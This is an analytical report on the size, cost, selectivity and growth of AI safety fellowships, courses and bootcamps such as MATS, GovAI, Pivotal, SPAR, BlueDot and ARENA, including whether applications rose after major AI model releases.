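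In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received job offers. Those cohorts were small, and if Anthropic was referring only to the first, the figure means between five and seven people. In a posting a few months later, Anthropic gave a range of 25–50%. Both figures could be right if the range describes individual cohorts and the 40% is an average. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit posted on the EA Forum, found that some organisations give different job-offer figures in different places, but did not name them.

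Anthropic's latest figure, which covers hires rather than offers, is that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Applied to all 200 fellows, that would be about 70 people, but the real number is probably somewhat lower because current fellows have not finished. This rate is high for a program open to people without a PhD or any experience in machine learning. Rumage describes the program as part of a wider competition for AI researchers, in which some companies offer pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A four-month trial on a stipend is cheap by comparison, and it lets the company see how someone works before hiring them.

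Someone who learns research at Anthropic and then does safety work there has still received real training and entered the field. Up to 65% of past fellows did not join the company, and most fellows have published work that outsiders can use. One group released a tool for tracing some of the internal steps by which a language model reaches an answer, and researchers elsewhere can run it on other models. OpenAI's announcement does not mention jobs at the company, although it refers to developing "the next generation of talent".

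Extra mentoring is harder to demonstrate, because a researcher who supervises an Anthropic fellow might otherwise have supervised someone at MATS. Anthropic named 14 possible mentors in 2024 and 15 in January 2026, with nine on both lists, but the second list was explicitly incomplete, so the two can't be used to measure how far supervision has expanded. MATS planned for about three-quarters more mentors in summer 2026 than it had a year earlier, while Anthropic's program was growing fastest. Company fellowships evidently did not reduce MATS's supply of mentors, so at least part of the supervision they provide is probably new.

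The program's safety track seems to train people who publish useful research, and Anthropic hires more than a third of them. How much the track adds to the field outside Anthropic depends on what the rest do next. Anthropic writes that it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number.

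## What other research fellowships report about their size

At least nine programs outside MATS and the AI companies give newcomers a mentored research project. Only GovAI and Pivotal have figures for both 2024 and 2025. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Program | Format | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 3 months, full-time, London or Washington | 36 (calculated) | 81 | About 100 (planned) | 9,700 in 2024; 18,000 in 2025 | 0.4–0.5% (calculated) |
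| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time, London | 15 | 38 | About 25 in one cohort | — | About 3% |
| SPAR | About 3 months, part-time, online, unpaid | — | About 300 in one round | — | — | 18–20%, fall 2025 (participants' estimates) |
| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months, in person, Berkeley | — | — | — | — | — |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, in small teams, London | — | — | — | — | — |
| ERA | 10 weeks, in person, Cambridge | — | — | — | — | About 1% (one applicant's estimate) |
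| PIBBSS | In person, paid | — | — | — | — | — |
| Future Impact Group (FIG) | — | — | — | — | — | Under 2% (a forum commenter) |
| AI Safety Camp | Online, unpaid | — | — | — | — | — |

Of these acceptance rates, only Pivotal's comes from the program itself. The others were calculated or reported second-hand, and they may not all count the same kind of application.

### Growth at GovAI and Pivotal

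GovAI is a policy research organisation whose seasonal fellows spend three months on a supervised AI governance project. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, a rise of 125%, which implies 36 in 2024. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000 over the same period.

The director's note in the same report gives 74 fellows for 2025, and GovAI does not explain the difference. The higher figure, 81, fits better with the report's plan to host around 100 fellows in 2026, which GovAI calls an increase of nearly 25%. Starting from 74, the increase would be about 35%.

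Much of GovAI's growth came from adding a cohort in Washington in 2025, which raised the number of cohorts from two a year to three. Applications per cohort rose 24%, from about 4,850 to 6,000, while the yearly total rose 86%. Places per cohort grew faster, from 18 to 27, so GovAI became slightly easier to get into, with applications per place falling from about 270 to about 220.

Even so, GovAI has by far the lowest acceptance rate in the table. It also received more than six times as many applications in 2025 as MATS, which received 2,750 completed applications across two rounds that year. GovAI does not say whether its total includes unfinished applications. Its subject also suits lawyers, economists and political scientists, most of whom would have no reason to apply for a technical fellowship. Either factor could explain a large part of the gap, so the totals can't be used to compare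 interest in policy with interest in technical research.

Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. For its June to August 2026 cohort, it planned about 25 fellows and described its acceptance rate as "typically around 3%". At that rate, it would have received roughly 1,270 applications for the 38 places in 2025. A Pivotal staff member has guessed that acceptance rates across the field have barely changed, because places have grown along with interest.

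Measuring from 2024 makes Pivotal's growth look steeper than it was. Its seven cohorts up to spring 2026 produced 129 alumni, an average of 18 each. If the 15 places in 2024 were a single cohort, it was smaller than usual. The planned 25 places are about a third above the average.

Pivotal also shortened its main application form for the 2026 cohort to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they chose. It did so after its calculator for deciding whether to apply showed how much the time mattered. Pivotal offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful applicant, which suggests that it still wanted more strong candidates despite rejecting about 97% of applicants.

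In 2025, GovAI and Pivotal together had 119 places, up from 51 the year before. MATS had 175 fellows in its two 2025 rounds, so an estimate of the field's growth based on MATS alone would leave out a good deal. But GovAI and Pivotal may not be typical of the smaller programs, since a program that has just doubled in size has more reason to publish its numbers than one that hasn't grown.

### Why an online program can grow faster

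SPAR admitted about 300 people in a single round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. It could do this largely because its participants work part-time, from home and without pay.

Pay and housing make up much of the difference. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing, plus travel and office meals. The stipend and accommodation alone would cost £2.4 million to £3 million for 300 people. Longer programs cost more. According to Larkin, Constellation's Astra fellowship pays $8,400 a month for five months, or $42,000 per fellow. Stipends for 300 Astra fellows would cost $12.6 million, more than the $11.9 million that GovAI spent on all its work in 2025.

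In-person programs also need desks. GovAI spent about a fifth of its budget on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out its London office, though its research staff use the office too. Its two British cohorts that year started in January and July, so the second could use the space the first had left. The Washington cohort could not use that space, and GovAI hired a coordinator for it months in advance. Pivotal and LASR Labs share space at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), as PIBBSS did in 2024. Sharing saves each program from renting its own office, but they can't all expand at the same time unless LISA does.

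About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows stayed on with fully funded extensions of up to six months. If the same share of a 25-person cohort does so, 17 or 18 people may still need funding and workspace when the next cohort arrives.

Fellows from abroad may also need visas. Larkin reports that ERA covers visa costs, meals and transport. ERA closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on September 13, four months before the start, which leaves time for interviews and paperwork. AI Safety Camp, which meets online, takes team applications from November 13 to 29. If its next edition starts in January, as the 2025 edition did, the camp needs at most about two months between the deadline and the start.

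Mentors' time is harder to save by running a program online. Each Pivotal fellow meets weekly with a mentor and gets further weekly support from a research manager, so 25 fellows need at least 25 mentor meetings a week. SPAR spreads the work over many mentors. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, which would mean about two participants per project if the round was as large as the one in 2025. A mentor can meet both participants at once, and supervising a part-time project takes less time each week than supervising someone full-time. To double in size, SPAR would still need either twice as many projects or larger teams.

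The number of participants also overstates how much research an online program supports. If 300 SPAR participants each worked 12 hours a week for 12 weeks, they would put in 43,200 hours, the same as 108 people working 40-hour weeks for ten weeks. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025, so on these assumptions SPAR would be about 10% larger than MATS in hours worked, rather than three times as large.

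Large rounds are also hard to administer. One applicant to SPAR's fall 2025 round was rejected from every project, although two mentors had wanted to take them on. Kairos, which runs SPAR, admitted the applicant after the mentors asked what had happened. A single case doesn't show that such mistakes are common.

Some programs fall between the two models. Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS) brings participants to Cambridge for the first two weeks and continues online, so it needs housing and desks for only a short time. Algoverse charges tuition for its main online research program, which lets it grow without donations. Its AI safety fellowship is free and, like most programs in the field, depends on philanthropic grants.

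### Programs with little published data

According to a LessWrong commenter who knows the program, FIG was fairly accessible to beginners in 2023 but later accepted fewer than 2% of applicants. Applications may have risen sharply or places may have been cut, but the comment includes neither number. Programs for beginners therefore aren't necessarily easier to enter than advanced ones. SPAR, which also takes people early in their careers, accepted about 18% of applicants in fall 2025, by one participant's estimate.

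ERA's 1% acceptance rate is also a participant's estimate, from someone who received an offer. The same person estimated that about 20% of applicants reached the second round and 3% reached the final interview. ERA publishes its fellows' names and projects, with separate lists for summer 2025 and winter 2026, so it ran at least two cohorts within a year. One fellow in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* had a doctorate in theoretical computer science and had already taken part in SPAR and ARENA, so three programs count the same person.

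Applications overlap even more. The person who reported ERA's rates had applied to seven programs for 2025–26, including SPAR, MATS, Astra and LASR Labs, and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. Many of the questions were similar, so an applicant could reuse answers, and Astra accepted the coding test score and references that MATS had already collected.

The available evidence on PIBBSS, which mainly recruits researchers from other disciplines, is about who took part. In its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that fellows were more senior on average than in 2023 and produced more publication-ready work. A fellow may be an established academic changing fields, for whom the program is a different kind of training from a first research project.

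Alumni records don't reliably supply the missing cohort sizes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, has over 200 profiles from MATS and 11 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it opened applications for summer 2026. A program with few profiles may therefore be small, or the dataset may be missing many of its alumni.

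### New programs and a near closure

GovAI's Washington fellowship began in October 2025. The same year, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together, launched a fellowship that funds students during their PhDs rather than for a three-month placement. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, an acceptance rate of 5.8%. Applications were up 35% on the first cohort, which implies about 178 applications that year.

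By November 2026, Larkin also listed two programs that grew out of the Generator Residency. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Larkin's directory also includes the Iliad Fellowship, with start dates in January and February 2027. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* ranks Iliad among the most competitive programs, alongside MATS, Astra and PIBBSS, though its author compiled the ranking with Claude and calls it "somewhat vibes based".

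None of the nine programs in the table appears to have merged or closed between 2024 and 2026. PIBBSS has changed its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), so a careless reader could count it as two programs.

AI Safety Camp, which was cheap to run but depended on a few donors, came closest to closing, during its money troubles of early 2024. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to turn the camp down, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. Another, who had taken part in spring 2022, replied that the camp had different aims from MATS and that MATS could not have replaced it for them. The camp ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025 and was recruiting again in late 2026.

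### What the added places are for

More fellowship places could mean more people working on the same problems or a wider range of problems. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and tagged each one with research themes. Garg, who had been applying to AI safety programs with little success, analysed the listings as bets on what the next researchers should learn. One theme Garg singles out is mechanistic interpretability.

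Project lists show what mentors want to supervise, which may differ from what participants end up doing. The listings also vary in size. A SPAR project may have two part-time participants, while a MATS stream may have several full-time fellows and mentors from more than one organisation. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, more than five times the number of fellows in a Pivotal cohort. Counting each listing once would therefore give SPAR's choice of subjects heavy weight, even though its places involve fewer hours.

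A single project can also cover several themes. In one project on the SPAR list, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to find patterns inside a model that indicate deception or power-seeking, and use them to stop an AI agent before it acts. The project has three tags (alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability), so it would count towards three themes.

Some of the places are for work at the edge of AI safety or outside it. Another SPAR project, with a mentor from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, is a search for lessons from other regulations that could apply to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Pivotal has a track for the overlap between AI and biology, and in 2026 it was hiring a research manager for biodefence. In the tenth edition of AI Safety Camp, a team of five worked on expanding PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the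 most powerful AI systems. All of these people count as participants in mentored projects, but a total for AI safety research would be smaller without biosecurity and campaigning.

GovAI has also added an Applied Track to its London fellowship, starting in summer 2026, for people who don't plan to do research but have experience in fields such as communications, operations, events or fundraising. They spend the three months on a practical project and attend the same kind of seminars as other fellows. GovAI said it added the track because demand for such staff was rising, and according to Larkin it is offering the track again in summer 2027. GovAI has not said how many of its roughly 100 places for 2026 are in the track, so the number of research places may have grown by less than the planned 25%.

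## Introductory courses, bootcamps and regional programs

BlueDot Impact trains far more people than any of the fellowships, largely because its courses are short, free and online. In most of them, participants read for two or three hours a week and then spend two hours in a live discussion group of about eight, led by a specialist. BlueDot Impact offers most courses in both five-week and five-day versions. AGI Strategy, which it recommends taking first, takes about 25 hours and is open to people of any background. It covers the incentives and risks around artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours and requires a basic understanding of how language models learn.

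### How many people BlueDot trains

BlueDot Impact's timeline lists 400 people trained for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026. Each figure could be annual or cumulative.

The second reading, that the figures are running totals, fits better. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact claimed more than 6,000 alumni on its home page. If the timeline gave yearly figures, BlueDot would have had 4,800 alumni at the end of 2024 and added only about 1,200 in the next fifteen months, just as it started running courses every month. If the figures are running totals, it trained about 500 people in 2023, 2,600 in 2024, 2,500 between January 2025 and March 2026, and at least 4,000 since then. The last increase may be partly an artefact, since organisations don't update round numbers on a home page every week.

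The total also includes people outside AI safety, because BlueDot teaches biosecurity too. It may include people who took The Future of AI, a two-hour course that anyone can do alone, but BlueDot doesn't specify.

Monthly courses began in 2025. By November 2026, Larkin listed application deadlines for AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance only a week apart. Frequent start dates probably raise enrolment even if interest stays the same, because someone who misses a deadline waits weeks rather than months. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,468,511 over two years for BlueDot, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*. BlueDot says it raised $5 million in total that year and $25 million in 2025. It needs the money partly because its discussion groups are small. Dividing 4,000 participants into groups of eight makes 500 groups,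 and each needs someone to lead it.

The only growth figure for BlueDot's applications is one Kidd heard in 2025, that they were multiplying by 4.7 a year. If that was right, and BlueDot trained roughly as many people in 2025 as in 2024, it must have turned away a much larger share of applicants. An open course doesn't necessarily take nearly everyone, and BlueDot does select. On its AGI Strategy page, it tells applicants "We don't care about your CV" and asks for drive and a readiness to act.

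### Applications and places at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, has published a detailed impact report on each round from 4.0 to 8.0. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. The application counts appear to include everyone who submitted the form.

| Round | Program dates | Application window | Applications | Selected | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
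| 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | July 6–20, 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 33 |
| 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | Jan 30–Feb 15, 2025 | 330–350 | 33 | 28 |
| 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | June 6–21, 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 27 |
| 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | Sept 30–Oct 18, 2025 | About 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | Feb 24–Mar 8, 2026 | 571 | 35 | 27 |
| 9.0 | Oct–Nov 2026 | Closed July 12, 2026 | — | About 30 (planned) | — |

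ARENA first reported about 350 applications for ARENA 5.0 and later revised this to about 330. The summary of its 8.0 report lists 30 offers, but a later section lists 35 people selected. The higher number fits the rest of the report, since eight of those selected couldn't attend and 27 started. One of the 27 left partway through.

ARENA's cohorts tripled in 2024, from 11 people in round 3.0 to 33 in round 4.0, and have not grown since. It now runs three rounds a year, so its yearly total has still risen, from 44 participants in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and about 85 in 2026 if round 9.0 fills its places. Applications fell by a fifth between the summer windows of 2024 and 2025, then rose by 63% to 73% between the late-winter windows of 2025 and 2026. ARENA selected about 9% of applicants for round 4.0, 11% for round 6.0 and 6% for round 8.0.

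ARENA's attendance figures show almost nothing about interest, because the bootcamp has only about 30 seats. Applications are a better measure. The latest round drew the most applications by a wide margin, in the shortest window, even though attendance has fallen since 2024. Enrolment measures interest directly only when a course admits everyone who applies. BlueDot falls between the two, because it can add discussion groups much more easily than ARENA can add desks but still turns people away.

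A BlueDot course takes less commitment than ARENA. ARENA participants work in London for about six hours a day for up to 25 days. That is up to 150 hours, six times as long as BlueDot's AGI Strategy course. ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels, its mailing list and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, so most of its applicants have already heard of the field. A rise in its applications is probably better evidence that more people want to change careers than that more people are curious about AI safety.

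ARENA's cohorts stayed the same size even though its funding grew. Open Philanthropy recommended £245,895 for ARENA in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) and £817,200 in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). If the second grant paid for rounds 5.0 to 7.0, it came to about £9,700 per participant. Space is a more likely limit than money. ARENA is based at the shared LISA office, where four participants in round 8.0 complained that crowding affected their concentration.

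### What ARENA teaches

The first week is an optional review of neural networks and PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build them. In the second week, participants build a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and look inside models for "circuits", groups of components that carry out one task. The third week covers reinforcement learning, first with agents in simulated environments and then with language models trained on human ratings. In the fourth week, participants write tests for dangerous abilities, build AI agents and run evaluations with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The last week is for careers talks and a short research project, often an attempt to reproduce a published result.

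ARENA added the evaluations week in 2024, when it knew of no good teaching material on the subject. For round 8.0 it added exercises on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

Participants rate their skills out of 10 at the start and end. They also estimate how many weeks they would have needed to learn alone what they were taught in four.

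| Round | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | — | — | — | 10.2 |
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

The gains are large and similar from round to round, but they are self-ratings without a comparison group. People who learn more may also realise how little they knew at the start, as some participants pointed out in round 6.0. ARENA then began asking participants to judge their first ratings in hindsight. In round 7.0, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or got it about right. ARENA's records also have small faults. Its report on round 6.0 gives two sets of starting scores, one of which is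 identical to the scores from round 5.0.

Many ARENA participants are not new to AI safety. Eight of the 26 who finished round 8.0 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and ARENA says that it is not a true entry-level program. This makes it harder to attribute participants' later jobs to the bootcamp. Six people had a full-time safety job lined up at the end of round 8.0, but all six had secured it before the bootcamp began. Two others were in hiring processes that had started because they were at ARENA.

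### Shorter bootcamps and hackathons

ARBOx compresses ARENA's material into two weeks. One round had five days on neural networks and interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and three on a project. At least four of its alumni have gone on to selective fellowships: two to LASR Labs, one to MATS and one to the Anthropic Fellows Program.

ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists funding for them, as well as $100,000 for a bootcamp at the University of California, Berkeley, on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More specialised courses are also appearing, such as the AI Security Bootcamp, which was recruiting for a San Francisco cohort in January 2027.

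Apart Research runs hackathons, in which teams around the world work on a research problem for a few days. Its Swarm Alignment Hackathon ran from November 6 to 8, 2026. Each hackathon is a one-off event, so its attendance doesn't belong in a count of bootcamp places.

A hackathon may be a cheaper way than a bootcamp to test someone's interest in technical safety work. ARENA described round 4.0 as a comparatively low-cost way for people to find out whether such work suits them, and two participants became less sure that it did. One reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid isn't cheap compared with a weekend with Apart. But a weekend is too short to teach reinforcement learning to someone who has never used it, and most ARENA participants come to learn.

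The Cambridge program MARS is a mentored research project rather than a bootcamp, so its participants resemble SPAR's more than ARENA's.

### Teaching or research sprints

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026) calls for replacing most of ARENA's exercises with research. The proposal comes from a research manager at MATS who has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA. After an optional week on research tools, participants would do four one-week projects: one on interpretability, one on evaluations, one on training models with known flaws to study, and one of their own choice. They would have to know the current course material before arriving, which an automated quiz could check.

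The proposal's main argument is that ARENA teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises have right answers and ready-made tests, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try and whether a result means anything. Another argument is that teaching assistants add less as language models get better at explaining the material. The proposal also suggests that ARENA mostly works as a signal to other programs, because it selects people who were likely to do well anyway. The evidence given is that ARBOx alumni have succeeded after only two weeks of training.

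James Hindmarch, who leads the ARENA program, suggested that the ARBOx evidence might instead show that a structured course makes people better applicants. He said ARENA's unpublished work on borderline applicants had found that attending had an effect, but he conceded that the signal from having attended might alone explain it. He agreed that four weeks of research would probably be more useful for people who already knew the material, but he worried that few such people would apply, because most struggle to learn it alone. Research programs are also more common than courses that teach technical skills, so another research program might add less.

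ARENA's surveys give little evidence that language models have made its teaching redundant. Participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the material alone have stayed between nine and eleven weeks since 2024, even though the models have improved greatly. Between rounds 4.0 and 8.0, the estimate for interpretability fell from 3.7 weeks to 2.4, but the estimate for reinforcement learning barely changed, from 3.2 weeks to 3.3. Evaluations is the exception, as participants in round 8.0 thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks. Only one of the 26 named it as their favourite part.

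These guesses come from people who chose to be taught in person, so they may favour ARENA. They also leave out the difficulty of finding the time and motivation to study alone, which may be the bigger obstacle. One participant in round 8.0 said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" rather than speed. A language model can explain backpropagation, but it doesn't set aside five weeks for study or provide a partner who expects the participant to turn up. ARBOx staff, replying to the proposal, also thought much of their program's value lay in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. They saw research sprints as a good next step after a bootcamp rather than a substitute.

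ARENA has kept its teaching weeks. In round 8.0 it also ran a hackathon, and participants liked having a second chance to do their own project. It plans broadly the same structure for round 9.0.

### Reach beyond the main centres

BlueDot and ARENA don't break down their totals by country, and the totals leave out people who train only with local groups in Africa, Latin America, Asia or Australia, so they can't be used to measure the size or growth of regional programs. ARENA does name the countries its participants come from, which gives some idea of who travels to London for its bootcamp.

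Every ARENA cohort has included people from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Round 4.0 also included people from India and South Africa, round 5.0 from Australia, China, Georgia, India, the Philippines and Singapore, and round 6.0 from Kenya, Argentina, Israel, the Philippines and South Korea. The list for round 7.0 includes no country in Africa or in South or East Asia, and the one for round 8.0 adds only Canada, India and Argentina to the usual three. The lists show no sign that ARENA's geographic reach widened as its applications grew. But a country is listed whether one participant or five came from it, and in a cohort of under 30, one or two acceptances can change the list.

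ARENA covers visa costs and travel to London but pays no stipend, so participants who have to leave a job lose up to five weeks' income. In 2024, several participants said the timetable gave them too little notice to arrange leave. ARENA now gives about six weeks' notice.

An online course avoids most of this. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria valued the attention to incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity, which they saw as the real drivers of the outcome. This account suggests that the course could help people who may want to influence policy at home and don't plan to become researchers in London or California, a purpose a coding bootcamp wouldn't serve. One account can't show how well BlueDot serves people outside Europe and North America.

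### New programs or larger ones

The argument for founding new programs is that they could reach people who never apply to the existing ones. Some can't move to London or Berkeley, some can't give up a salary or work full-time on something new, and others look at a fellowship's past participants and conclude that it isn't meant for them. Expanding MATS or Astra would do little for these people, but a program in their own city or for their own profession might help. Suggestions include shared workspaces for SPAR participants who live far from a hub, and programs for open-source programmers, startup founders, management consultants, financial traders or military historians.

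ARENA's records offer some support for the practical part of this argument. Of the 133 people it selected in rounds 5.0 to 8.0, 26 (about one in five) didn't attend the round they were selected for, though some only postponed, including three who deferred from round 6.0 to 7.0. ARENA attributes most of the recent cases to personal circumstances. These people wanted to come, had passed a coding test and an interview, and would have had their costs covered. Others in the same position presumably never applied.

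It is much less certain whether people stay away because they don't feel like the target audience. Nobody knows how many capable candidates the large programs lose this way, and someone who already cares about AI risk may well apply to a famous fellowship even if it usually admits people with different backgrounds. Well-known programs also attract applicants that new ones can't reach in their first years. Supporters of new programs reply that these draw people willing to take a chance on something unproven, who may do especially well later. Comparing the first cohorts of several programs with their later ones could test this, but the comparison would have to account for early participants having had more time to build a career and having entered a field with fewer competitors.

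A new program needs its own staff, premises and reputation before it trains anyone, while an established one can sometimes reach a new group by adding a track, as MATS did with biosecurity and GovAI did with its Applied Track. So even if new programs reach different people, they aren't necessarily a better choice for founders and funders than expanding old ones. New tracks work less well for people who can't travel, so the case for a separate program is strongest when distance keeps people away and weakest when an existing program's image does.

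Another objection is that paid jobs are scarcer than training. If funding limits the number of posts, people who finish a program and find no work may lose their new skills or leave the field, wasting the effort of training them. BlueDot Impact tries to ease this problem with grants, advertised at $20,000 to $200,000, for people leaving a job to enter the field, but that money eventually runs out. The objection applies equally to expanding MATS and to opening a new bootcamp in Nairobi or São Paulo. It applies less to programs for people such as civil servants or security engineers, who can use the training in jobs they already have.

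## Whether applications jumped after reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models and AI agents, which both appeared in this period, might have drawn people into AI safety. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The first one widely available to the public was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Both made AI visibly more capable, which may have worried people or persuaded them that they could contribute. Applications to safety programs may have jumped as a result, or they may already have been growing steadily and would have kept growing at about the same rate anyway.

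If there was a jump, applications should have risen well above their earlier trend soon after a major release and stayed there. The rise should appear at more than one program and come mostly from first-time applicants. If growth was steady, applications to each round should have exceeded those to the same season's round a year earlier by roughly the same percentage, regardless of what companies released in between. Steady growth can look like a surge on a chart of raw numbers. A program that grows 40% a year from 1,000 applicants gains 400 in the first year and 560 in the second, although its growth rate hasn't changed.

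The claim that model releases caused applications to jump also needs a time limit. Without one, any rise would fit the claim, because AI companies release models so often that every application window follows a release. A fair test is whether applications rose in the first or second window after a release.

### Releases and application windows

Only MATS and ARENA have dated counts for several windows. The table puts them in order with the main releases and one later event.

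| Date | Release, event or application window | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | MATS, summer 2024 round | 1,184 |
| July 6–20, 2024 | ARENA 4.0 | About 350 |
| Sept 11–Oct 6, 2024 | MATS, winter 2024–25 round | 878 |
| Sept 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| Jan 30–Feb 15, 2025 | ARENA 5.0 | 330–350 |
| Feb 24, 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a coding agent | |
| Mar 19–Apr 18, 2025 | MATS, summer 2025 round | 1,454 |
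| Apr 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, a stronger reasoning model | |
| May 16, 2025 | OpenAI previews its Codex coding agent | |
| June 6–21, 2025 | ARENA 6.0 | About 280 |
| Late Aug–Oct 2, 2025 | MATS, winter 2026 round | 1,296 |
| Sept 30–Oct 18, 2025 | ARENA 7.0 | About 370 |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| Dec 16, 2025–Jan 18, 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 round | 2,210 |
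| Feb 24–Mar 8, 2026 | ARENA 8.0 | 571 |
| May 12–June 7, 2026 | MATS, autumn 2026 round | — |
| July 16, 2026 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents | |
| Closed Sept 6, 2026 | MATS, winter 2027 round | — |

The winter 2024–25 round comes closest to a direct test of whether the first reasoning model raised applications. MATS opened applications the day before o1-preview came out and closed them 24 days after the release. Only 878 people completed an application, the lowest count in the MATS series. Any immediate increase from the release was too small to offset whatever else kept the round small.

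However, 878 is about double the 429 applicants MATS reported for the previous winter, 2023–24. The older figure may not count the same thing, so the comparison is weak evidence of a jump, but it means the low count can't prove that o1-preview had no effect.

MATS closed first-stage applications for its summer 2025 round two days after o3 was released, so o3 had almost no time to affect that round. Claude Code had been available for 23 days when those applications opened, but only as a preview. The summer 2026 round is the clearest candidate for a jump, since it opened 22 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and drew the most applications of any round.

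### Growth at MATS

The changes from one round to the next, using the completed applications that MATS counts, swing widely. The same-season comparisons are steadier.

| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 to winter 2024–25 | −26% |
| Winter 2024–25 to summer 2025 | +66% |
| Summer 2025 to winter 2026 | −11% |
| Winter 2026 to summer 2026 | +71% |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | +23% |
| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 | +48% |
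| Summer 2025 to summer 2026 | +52% |

Applications rose 71% between the last two rounds, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. They had risen almost as much, 66%, between the previous winter and summer, so a large part of the 71% is probably seasonal. Students being free in summer may not explain much of the seasonal difference, because MATS found that the share of applicants enrolled at a university stayed in a fairly narrow band from winter 2024–25 onward. That share should have dropped each winter if it were mainly students who stayed away.

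The same-season comparisons also need a correction, because the two most recent summer deadlines were nine months apart rather than twelve. A 52% rise in nine months is equivalent to about 74% a year, which makes the yearly rates 23%, 48% and 74%. That looks more like acceleration than steady growth or one sudden step. The correction is appropriate only if interest builds up month by month. If most people consider applying once a year, when they plan their summer, 52% is the better figure.

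Steady growth still fits the counts fairly well. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, applications grew by a factor of 1.87, or 1.37 per year. At that rate, summer 2025 would have had about 1,620 applications, but the actual count was 10% lower. If winter rounds draw about two-thirds of the applications the summer trend predicts, the expected counts for the two winters are about 910 and 1,250, both within 4% of the actual counts. The fit is close partly because it uses three adjustable numbers (a starting level, a growth rate and a winter discount) to describe only five counts.

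The counts are also consistent with a jump. If summer applications had kept growing at 23%, the summer 2026 round would have had about 1,790. It had 2,210, so the jump would be about 420 applications. Five counts are too few to tell which description is right. Only one predates o1-preview, so the series has no earlier trend for comparison, and a single unusual round can change the result.

MATS's move to central review adds to the difficulty, because no same-season comparison that ends in 2026 has the same process at both ends.

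### Kidd's higher growth rate

In November 2025, Kidd wrote that applications from prospective fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the 1,184 applications of summer 2024 would have grown to about 3,840 by summer 2026, far more than the 2,210 MATS received. He didn't say which years he used or which kind of application he counted.

He wrote before the summer 2026 window opened, so he can't have used its count. In the data available to him, completed applications grew 23% from summer to summer and 48% from winter to winter, both well below 80%. He may have started from an earlier year. Applications rose from 429 in winter 2023–24 to 1,296 in winter 2026, a factor of 1.74 a year, which is close to his 1.8 and to the 1.7 he gave elsewhere in 2025.

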